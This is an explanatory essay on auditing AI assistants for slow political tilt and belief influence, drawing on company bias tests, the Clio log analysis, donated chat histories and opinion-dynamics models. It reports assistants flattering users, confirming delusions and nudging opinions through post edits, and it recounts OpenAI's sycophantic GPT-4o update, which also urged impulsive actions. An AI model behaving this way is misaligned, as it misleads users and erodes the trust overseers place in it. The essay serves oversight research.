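Here x_t is this week's score, m is the normal score and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the change the auditor wants to catch. The running total S_t rises when the score is higher than m + k and falls when it is lower, but never drops below zero. The auditor investigates when S_t passes a chosen limit.

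In the invented example below, x_t is the percentage of favourable answers, with a sampling error of 1.6 points. The normal score is 50, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 6. After week 4, the company releases a new version whose true rate of favourable answers is 52%.

| Week | Score (x_t) | x_t − m − k | Running total (S_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 48.7 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
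| 4 | 49.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 52.8 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 51.1 | +0.1 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 53.0 | +2.0 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 50.6 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 52.7 | +1.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 52.9 | +1.9 | **7.1** |

The alarm goes off in week 10, six weeks into the new version. No single score would have triggered it, because an ordinary 5% test flags only scores below 46.9 or above 53.1.

With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 12 years and detect a lasting two-point rise after about seven weeks on average. An auditor who checked each week separately at the same false-alarm rate would need a score above 54.7 to raise an alarm, and would take about 22 weeks on average to detect the same rise. To detect a fall, the auditor runs a second chart with x_t and m swapped.

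The normal score has to stay fixed for as long as the auditor wants to track slow change. If the auditor reset it after every release, ten releases that each added half a point could raise the rate by five points without setting off the alarm.

The chart also can't show what caused a change. A war or a court ruling may alter how any careful writer would answer a question, so it helps to run the same questions on several assistants. If all of them change in the same week, an outside event is the most likely explanation, and if only one does, its maker has probably changed something.

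### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, mostly of tone rather than fact: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason.

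The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, where lower is better, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral or mildly slanted ones, which produced little, and the effect was stronger for charged liberal questions than for charged conservative ones.

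OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure that Minici and colleagues cite, that could be up to 250,000 answers a day. The rate among political answers must be higher, since most conversations aren't about politics. If 2% of answers were political, up to 0.5% of those could show bias.

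The larger problem is that this estimate counts only answers that look biased on their own. An assistant that describes a policy favourably 52% of the time instead of 50% might not produce a single answer that a grader would flag. The 0.01% figure is therefore good evidence that blatant bias is rare in ordinary use, but it is almost no evidence for or against a slight tilt. The overall score also doesn't show the direction of any bias. An assistant with equal faults on both sides could get the same score as one whose faults all favour the left, although only the second has a tilt.

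Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 mirrored pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests range from persuasive essays to funny stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counts as even-handed if the model engages with both requests in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. If the pairs were independent, a test of this size would usually detect only differences of about 2.3 points or more between models scoring near 95%, so the order of the top four means little. Anthropic also tested its own models with the standing instructions that Claude's users get but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so the comparison wasn't always between finished products.

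Anthropic has repeated the test several times. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports April scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, according to its *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

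According to the system card, older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards because Anthropic routinely updates the evaluation. The 98.3% and 94.9% are comparable with each other, but not necessarily with the 2025 scores. Outsiders therefore can't put the published figures on a cumulative-sum chart. Anthropic could solve this by running each new version of the test on the same few old models and publishing the results.

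In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a small outside test in which a non-Anthropic judge found two of those models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it. In repeated tests, the site found stronger evidence of uneven answers from GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

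OpenAI has disclosed less about its newer models. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, refers to the 2025 evaluation but gives no new scores.

A score of 99% is strong evidence against frequent, obvious favouritism but weaker evidence against a slight tilt. Each pair either passes or fails, so every pair might pass even if one side's essays were always a little warmer. Anthropic acknowledges that a looser test would miss subtle bias in word choice, and that one strict enough to catch every difference would fail almost any model. An auditor looking for slow effects should record the size and direction of the difference in each pair and average them, as Phan and colleagues did in the study of Christianity and Islam described earlier.

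Companies also train their models to be even-handed, and Anthropic has published the questions it uses to test this. A model could improve on familiar kinds of request without improving as much on others. Outside auditors can guard against this by keeping some of their questions secret.

### Scorers have a slant too

When Anthropic compared graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed for only 85%. Consistency is useful, but two graders can also agree by chance or because they miss the same things. If each passed a random 90% of pairs, which is close to the average score of the six models, they would agree on 82% of them. The observed 92% is a little over halfway from that chance level to perfect agreement.

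Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows where the graders differed on a smaller sample of 250 prompts. They differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, such as those in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude's stricter grading seems better for research on tone, since a difference in persuasiveness is what the audit is meant to detect. But a company whose model grades its competitors has a conflict of interest, even if the grades are fair.

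A constant slant in the scorer distorts comparisons over time less than it distorts a claim that an assistant is neutral. If a scorer always marks liberal answers two points too high, the error appears in both the old and new scores and cancels when the auditor subtracts them, but it remains in any single score used to judge neutrality.

Another approach is to ask users whether answers seem slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the instructions produced answers that more users trusted. An advantage of this approach is that no AI company controls users' perceptions. But perceptions are a poor test of neutrality on questions of fact, because an accurate answer may seem slanted to someone who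 is mistaken. And if an assistant slowly changed what people considered normal, their ratings would change too, which could hide part of the tilt.

### Tilts that a left–right test can miss

Mirrored political pairs reveal only the kind of tilt the auditor thought to look for. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked instead for a preference for whatever policy is already in place. In one of their examples, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a chatbot advised a political staffer against introducing a pause for wind turbines during bird migration, which would forfeit 1% of the emissions saved. When the pause already existed and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

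The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each one both as a new policy and as an existing one. They collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots, which recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so the pattern seems widespread, and two newer models from 2026 showed it too. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating.

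A gap of 36 points is very large for this subject. An auditor could usually detect it with fewer than 30 answers to each version, compared with thousands for a two-point tilt. But a left–right test could miss it completely, because the left favours some existing policies and the right favours others. An assistant with this tilt could make people a little less willing to support any reform, without moving them left or right.

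It's debatable whether this is a fault. Repealing a policy has downsides, and an existing policy has usually passed some scrutiny, so a sensible adviser might demand more evidence for a change. That argument justifies a modest gap more easily than a doubling of the approval rate for the same trade-off.

Test questions can also give different results from real ones. Minici and colleagues note that political questionnaires and forced choices may overstate bias compared with ordinary requests. They can also miss bias, as an experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* shows. The researchers asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. They used text classifiers to score how strongly each post favoured its subject before and after editing, and found consistent leans in every model family.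 Google's Gemma 3, for example, made the posts in one of the two collections more favourable to every topic except atheism.

The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited posts. On atheism, the models expressed positive views when asked but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction, so an auditor who asked only for opinions would have got the direction wrong. The classifiers may have made errors, and human readers did not check whether the edited posts sounded different. Only usage logs can show how often people make each kind of request and what tone they get in reply.

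### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

The same study audited a feature that people use, the "Explain this post" button on the social network X, which asks Grok to give background on another user's post. X has published the instructions it sends to Grok, so outsiders can reproduce the feature closely.

The researchers chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account. They ran each post through Grok five times and got three statements each time, or 1,170 in all. GPT-5.4 then classified each statement as for abortion rights, against them or neutral.

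For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated statements about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points. The range is wide because the audit covered only 78 posts, regardless of how many statements Grok made about each. The audit would usually have detected a gap of about 20 points but missed a much smaller one.

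A gap between two groups of posts doesn't prove a tilt, because the pro-life posts might have contained claims that were easier to support. The researchers largely removed this objection by leaving out one of the four guidelines in X's instructions at a time while keeping the posts the same. Only one guideline, which asked for "truthful and based insights" and for "challenging mainstream narratives", significantly increased the gap. Including it added 20 points, with a margin from 11 to 28. Without it, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

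This is unusually clear evidence that a company's wording can create a tilt. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone reading it might not have predicted the effect. An audit can't show whether X intended this. The posts date from 2016 and concern one subject, so the result may not describe how Grok treats current posts or other issues. The study also didn't measure whether anyone who read the explanations changed their mind.

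### How a tilt could spread from person to person

To estimate what such a tilt might do to public opinion, the researchers adapted a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In this model, people repeatedly revise their opinions by combining what they originally thought with what they hear from others:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij y_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and x_i(0) is the opinion they started with. Their stubbornness, λ_i, is the weight between 0 and 1 that they give to that starting opinion. W_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The opinion that person j appears to hold is y_j(t), which equals j's real opinion when there is no assistant but can differ from it if an assistant edits or explains j's posts.

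In a hypothetical example, Ann and Ben listen only to each other. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ann's support for a policy starts at 40 and Ben's at 60. Both have a stubbornness of 0.5. An assistant edits all their messages, making each one sound two points more favourable to the policy than its author is. In the first round, Ann moves to 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (60 + 2) = 51, and Ben moves to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (40 + 2) = 51.

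| Round | Ann | Ben | Average | Average without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | 46.5 | 56.5 | 51.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 49.25 | 54.25 | 51.75 | 50 |
| Eventually | 48.7 | 55.3 | 52 | 50 |

The shift grows because each person passes on an opinion the assistant has already influenced, and the assistant then adds another two points. It stops growing because both people keep returning to their starting opinions. A constant tilt of c points eventually moves the average opinion by c(1 − λ)/λ points.

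The result is very sensitive to λ and also depends on whether the tilt is constant. Editing might instead pull every message towards a particular position, so that the effect weakens as people approach it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* analyses this case. If a message keeps a fraction q of its author's opinion and takes the rest from the assistant's position, the eventual shift is the initial tilt multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − q)). This formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence. The last column below uses q = 0.9 and an assistant whose position is 70, which also gives an initial tilt of two points because an average message moves from 50 to 52.

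| Stubbornness (λ) | Eventual shift with a constant tilt | Eventual shift with a pull towards 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 9.5 |

Conversation shrinks a two-point tilt to half a point among stubborn people, but makes it several times larger among people who mostly follow others. The study also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing behavior estimated from Gemma 3. Across the settings tried, the largest eventual shift was 8.9 times the initial one.

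Spillover can lead a survey to get the direction of an assistant's effect wrong. Suppose, in the same example, that only Ben uses the assistant and λ is again 0.5. Ann reads Ben's edited messages, while Ben reads Ann's own words. Ann, who doesn't use the assistant, eventually moves by 1.33 points, and Ben moves by 0.67. A researcher who subtracted Ann's shift from Ben's would conclude that the assistant had the opposite effect. This applies to assistants that edit what people write to others. An assistant that answers Ben's questions would influence Ben first.

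### What decides whether the tilt grows or fades

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the pull of the starting opinion never weakens. If Ann and Ben stopped using the assistant, the shift in their opinions would halve in each round and eventually disappear. An older model, published by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, has no such pull. In that model, a constant tilt of two points would add two points in every round until opinions reached the end of the scale, and the shift would remain after people stopped using the assistant. Real people are probably somewhere in between, because an opinion held for long enough may become the new starting point.

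*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found such a pattern in a different kind of simulation. The researchers had 200 AI agents imitate Reddit users discussing abortion, and added 80 others that argued against the majority's view. When they removed the 80 after 10 rounds, opinion largely returned to where it would have been without them. Removing them after 30 rounds led to about the same outcome as keeping them for all 50.

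The simulation by He and colleagues also had a threshold. Adding five or 20 persuasive agents made no detectable difference, and an effect appeared only with 40. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a constant tilt, by contrast, halving the tilt halves the shift. If real discussion has thresholds, a very slight tilt might have no lasting effect. But the 80 agents argued openly for a position, and the people they persuaded were language models, so the simulation is weak evidence about how humans respond to tone.

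Both kinds of model also leave out influences that would probably weaken a tilt. Readers may discount a post that sounds AI-written, and authors may reject an edit that doesn't express their view. News events or assistants with the opposite tilt could offset it, and a new version of the assistant might reverse it. But if the most influential people were the heaviest users, a tilt could spread further than the balanced formula predicts.

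Researchers can measure some of the missing quantities. They can audit assistants to estimate the initial tilt and check whether it is constant. To estimate stubbornness on a topic, they could show people edited or unedited posts from others in their network and measure how far their opinions move. Forecasting would still require knowing how long a round lasts. The model doesn't specify this, so the same result could describe a shift that takes a month or one that takes twenty years.

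## Usage logs and donated chat histories

Usage logs, the stored records of real conversations, contain the questions people ask outside an audit and the answers they get. The logs also reveal medical problems, family quarrels and business secrets, so AI companies have looked for ways to study them without anyone reading the conversations.

### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with four main steps:

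1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the answers that lie close together.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few users. For each group that remains, a model writes a title and a short description.
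4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that reveals private information.

The analyst sees only the descriptions and the size of each group. For multiple-choice questions, Clio skips the grouping and counts the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes one such question, whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, so the method can measure at least some aspects of tone.

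Clio, a tool for analyzing chat logs, is also cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Studying rare subjects costs more because the tool has to process many conversations to find a few relevant ones. If one conversation in 2,000 were about nuclear power, collecting the 4,900 answers needed to detect a two-point tilt would require processing 9.8 million conversations, which would cost about $4,800 at that rate.

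Researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects to test Clio's accuracy. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy on tone could be considerably lower, because judging whether an answer about taxes was slightly too warm is much harder than recognising that the conversation is about taxes.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could check the conversations. The teams had practised on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but some questions that worked there failed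 on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

A model that has to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. If a researcher asked it how the assistant had slanted each answer, it would therefore report slant in every answer. Anthropic recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable".

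Each study also drew a new random sample, so the tool can show that answers to users in general changed between April and October, but it can't track any one user over that period.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details, so Clio's privacy claims are in dispute. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to examine the outside teams' data, and the specialists could not identify any users.

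### How much of the conversation is political

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* used AI classifiers to label the users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025. It found political content in 3.9% of the conversations. Its definition of political content was broad and included requests for help with a complaint to a public agency or for an explanation of a welfare benefit.

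Three-quarters of those conversations come from WildChat, whose users got access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Most of the others come from a website for comparing models, and a small share from people who made their conversations public through a link. The share of conversations that were political varied several-fold between platforms. The 3.9% figure is therefore only a rough guide to what people ask in private.

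A company's logs don't have this problem, although they cover only its own users. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. That is at most 25 conversations in the sample, so the true share could easily be 50% higher.

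These shares help estimate how often an assistant has a chance to influence someone. A person who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on politics, fewer than three about elections, and usually well below one about any single policy. People presumably vary widely around these averages, with some discussing politics every day and many never doing so.

Requests for advice on how to vote are rare, but they may matter disproportionately. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters often know little about those races and measures, and in the ranked-choice voting experiment described earlier, people new to the subject were the most susceptible to slant and flattery.

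### When users start asking different things

On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share had grown roughly tenfold since the October analysis. Such a shift in topics can change the average tone of an assistant's political answers even if it answers every question exactly as before.

In the invented example below, an analyst measures how often the assistant hedges (qualifies its answer with phrases such as "some experts argue"). The assistant hedges often about immigration but rarely about where to vote.

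| Subject | Share of political conversations, September | Share, election week | Hedged answers, September | Hedged answers, election week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting procedures | 10% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Taxes and services | 60% | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| Immigration | 30% | 20% | 60% | 62% |
| **Average, actual mix** | | | **43%** | **31%** |
| **Average, September mix** | | | **43%** | **45%** |

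The assistant hedged slightly more on every subject in election week, but the simple average for hedging fell by 12 points because half the questions that week were about voting procedures, which have straightforward answers. The average alone makes the assistant seem to have become much blunter.

Reweighting corrects this by using the same mix of subjects for both periods:

adjusted average = Σ wₛ × pₛ

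Here pₛ is the share of hedged answers on subject s in a given period, and wₛ is that subject's share of conversations in September. For election week this gives 0.1 × 12 + 0.6 × 42 + 0.3 × 62, or 45%, which reflects the true rise of two points.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 political conversations in election week, only 3,000 are about taxes, but they have to count for 60% of the total. The sampling error is 0.63 points, compared with 0.48 if the mix had stayed the same, and reducing it to 0.48 would take about three-quarters more conversations.

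Reweighting also depends on categories that group similar requests. If people asking about immigration mostly wanted help with visa forms in September and arguments about deportation in election week, reweighting the immigration category as a whole would not correct for that change. Narrower categories would help, but they contain fewer conversations, and a tool like Clio discards the smallest groups. Users' wording can change too, because people who feel strongly ask more slanted questions. An audit avoids these problems by repeating the same questions.

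Sometimes the analyst shouldn't correct for changes in the mix of topics. If a new version of an assistant ends its answers by offering to explain the candidates' views on crime, more people will ask about crime. That increase would be an effect of the assistant, the kind agenda-setting researchers look for, and reweighting would remove it.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published study of how an assistant might mislead its users. It used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three risks: that the user would come away with distorted beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand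 it important personal decisions.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe categories, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases the assistant confirmed a delusion, such as the user's belief in a government plot against them, or made up information. Across moderate and severe cases, the most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare.

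With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is negligible, but classifier error is not. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of all conversations rated severe. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that test is too loose to rule out such an error rate. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which would make the estimate slightly too low.

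The result is good evidence that extreme cases are rare, but like OpenAI's estimate of biased answers, it has little bearing on slight tilts. Even the mild category covers visible faults, such as flattery or failing to correct small errors.

Sharma and colleagues state that privacy restrictions limited them to analyzing transcripts one at a time. Someone who discussed vaccines with Claude every week for a year would appear as 52 unrelated people, and perhaps none of the conversations would merit a flag.

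The researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. They also looked for signs that beliefs had changed, such as users saying that Claude had opened their eyes or acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a probable lower bound, since most people who change their minds have no reason to report it. Some of these users may already have held the belief and been glad to hear it confirmed, but nobody can tell how many without a measurement from before the conversation.

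Users seemed to like the flagged conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on the AI's advice or judgement and shown signs of regret. People who rate conversations are a self-selected group, but the pattern suggests that a company can't rely on complaints to discover that its assistant is misleading people. Training a model on such ratings might even reinforce the problem.

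Flagged conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly from about June 2025. Ordinary Claude.ai conversations were not available for the whole period, so this analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump.

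A change in subjects explains at most part of the rise in the rate of flagged conversations. Conversations on the six riskiest subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The people giving feedback may have changed as well. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include ten flagged ones and 500 complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the mistakes, and with them the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the flagged share rises from 1% to 1.3% even though the number flagged is still ten. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not determine how much each explanation contributed.

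### Following the same person for years

Users can download their own chat histories and give them to researchers. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) did this by using their right under European data protection law to obtain a copy of their data. Unlike a single transcript, a donated history shows how one person's use changed over time. Researchers can also survey the donors, which they can't do with an anonymous sample.

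*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used a model to label each message, then shared only the labels with the researchers.

The labels separated requests for a verdict, such as whether a manager was unfair to criticise you, from requests for help in reaching one, such as what might make such criticism fair or unfair. Cheng and colleagues call the first kind "oracle" use. Its share rose steadily over the period, while the share of requests for a set of options to choose from fell.

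The trend had a correlation with time of 0.80, which measures how steady the rise was, not its size. An average over donors can also rise because the mix of donors changes from year to year. Donors whose histories go back to December 2022 were among ChatGPT's first users and may differ from people who joined later. Comparing each person's messages with their own earlier ones avoids this problem.

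Growing reliance of this kind gives an assistant more opportunities to shift beliefs, though it is not itself a belief shift. It mostly concerns personal matters, and someone who lets Claude decide whether they should change jobs may not let it decide how they vote.

Before seeing the analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with thinking and underestimate how often they asked for a verdict. A survey asking how much people rely on an assistant's judgement would therefore get misleading answers, which strengthens the earlier case for automatic records.

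Cheng and colleagues also analysed 95,405 messages from a three-week trial in which 1,015 Americans talked to a randomly assigned assistant that was flattering, challenging or balanced. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering assistant, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. This is good evidence that an assistant's manner changes what people ask it, so correcting for the mix of questions here would hide a real effect.

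Over the three weeks, oracle requests showed a statistically significant rise among users of the flattering assistant but not among users of the balanced one. This is weak evidence that flattery has a growing effect, because the balanced group's requests also tended to rise, and the difference between the two trends may be due to chance.

### Who donates

In Cheng and colleagues' study, 932 people started the screening survey and 139 qualified, mainly by using an assistant regularly for personal matters and having had more than 50 conversations. Of those 139, 52 completed the study. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 eligible people (27%) shared their ChatGPT histories.

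People whose chats contain things they want to keep private are presumably less willing to donate them. If 20% of users often discuss politics with an assistant, and they are half as likely as other users to donate their histories, they will make up only 11% of donors. If the people who decline to donate also confide most in the assistant, the donated histories will understate its influence as well.

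Donated chat histories also provide far less information than the number of messages suggests. Testing whether heavier use goes with a particular belief requires comparing people, so the sample size is the number of donors, however many messages each one wrote. By the earlier formula for correlations, a researcher with 52 donors could usually detect only correlations of about 0.39 or more. With 767 donors, the threshold is about 0.10, the typical correlation between television viewing and beliefs in cultivation research.

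### Can text reveal a change of mind?

Companies could measure belief shifts without surveying anyone if a model could estimate from a conversation how far the user's opinion had moved, but most political conversations contain little evidence of the user's opinion. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that only a small minority of them contained an explicit opinion, because people mostly wanted information or help with a text.

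A model required to infer a user's attitude even when the chat gives no evidence of it may invent one. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers gives the hypothetical example of asking Claude for each user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is stationary.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested such predictions against measured beliefs. They asked 1,035 people in the US and the UK to pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and to rate a related belief from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again. In some versions the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as selling something, or benign.

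Other models then tried to predict each person's shift. Their predictions correlated with the measured shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for 9% to 25% of the variation. Text therefore contains some information about belief change, but this was a favourable test because everyone discussed a subject directly related to the belief being measured.

Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging how persuasive a text is. None of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved. Counting manipulative conversations is thus a poor way to measure influence, because people may resist an obvious trick and still be swayed by an unremarkable answer. Shen and colleagues did not test the severity ratings that Sharma and colleagues used. Those ratings might do better, but they need to be checked in the same way before anyone uses them to measure belief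 change.

Some of the models consistently overestimated belief shifts, and others consistently underestimated them. Averaging over a million conversations would not remove these errors. If a model overestimates by two points on average, its estimate of the population's average shift will also be two points too high, which is four times the half-point shift in the earlier example. If the errors had been random, they would have cancelled out, and a correlation of 0.4 would have been good enough to measure the average shift.

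As with a biased scorer in an audit, the error would cancel in a comparison between two versions of an assistant only if it were the same for both, and it might well differ. A warmer version could lead users to write more thanks and compliments, which a model might mistake for agreement.

Researchers could correct the error in predicted belief shifts by surveying a random sample of users before and after their conversations and comparing the measured shifts with the predicted ones. The predictions would not greatly reduce the number of users they need to survey. If the shifts vary between people with a standard deviation of one unit, detecting an average shift of 0.02 units takes about 19,600 surveyed users. Predictions that correlate with the measured shifts at 0.5 would reduce that to about 14,700, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to about 17,800. Attributing the shift to the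 assistant would also require a comparison group.

It is also unclear whether a method tested on single conversations would work for slow change. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that some effects of assistants, including subtle changes in users' perspectives, become visible only over long periods of use. Donated histories could help test the method over such periods. Researchers would survey donors about several political issues, survey them again a year later, and use a model to predict how each person's views changed from the messages in between. A sample of 767 donors would be enough to show whether these predictions were anywhere near as accurate over a year as over ten turns.

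## What AI companies could detect with their own data

AI companies, unlike outside researchers, know which version of an assistant each user had and what it answered, and they can randomly choose who gets a new version first. But they also have to measure the right outcome, as OpenAI learned in April 2025, when it released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

### The flattering update

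OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape the model's manner.

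The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

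Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. No launch test measured flattery, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the experts' concerns and released the update.

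OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and early usage that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

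OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI's change of tone had passed checks that measured user satisfaction. People often like being flattered, so a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Ratings can mislead in other cases too. As described earlier, Claude's users gave a larger share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

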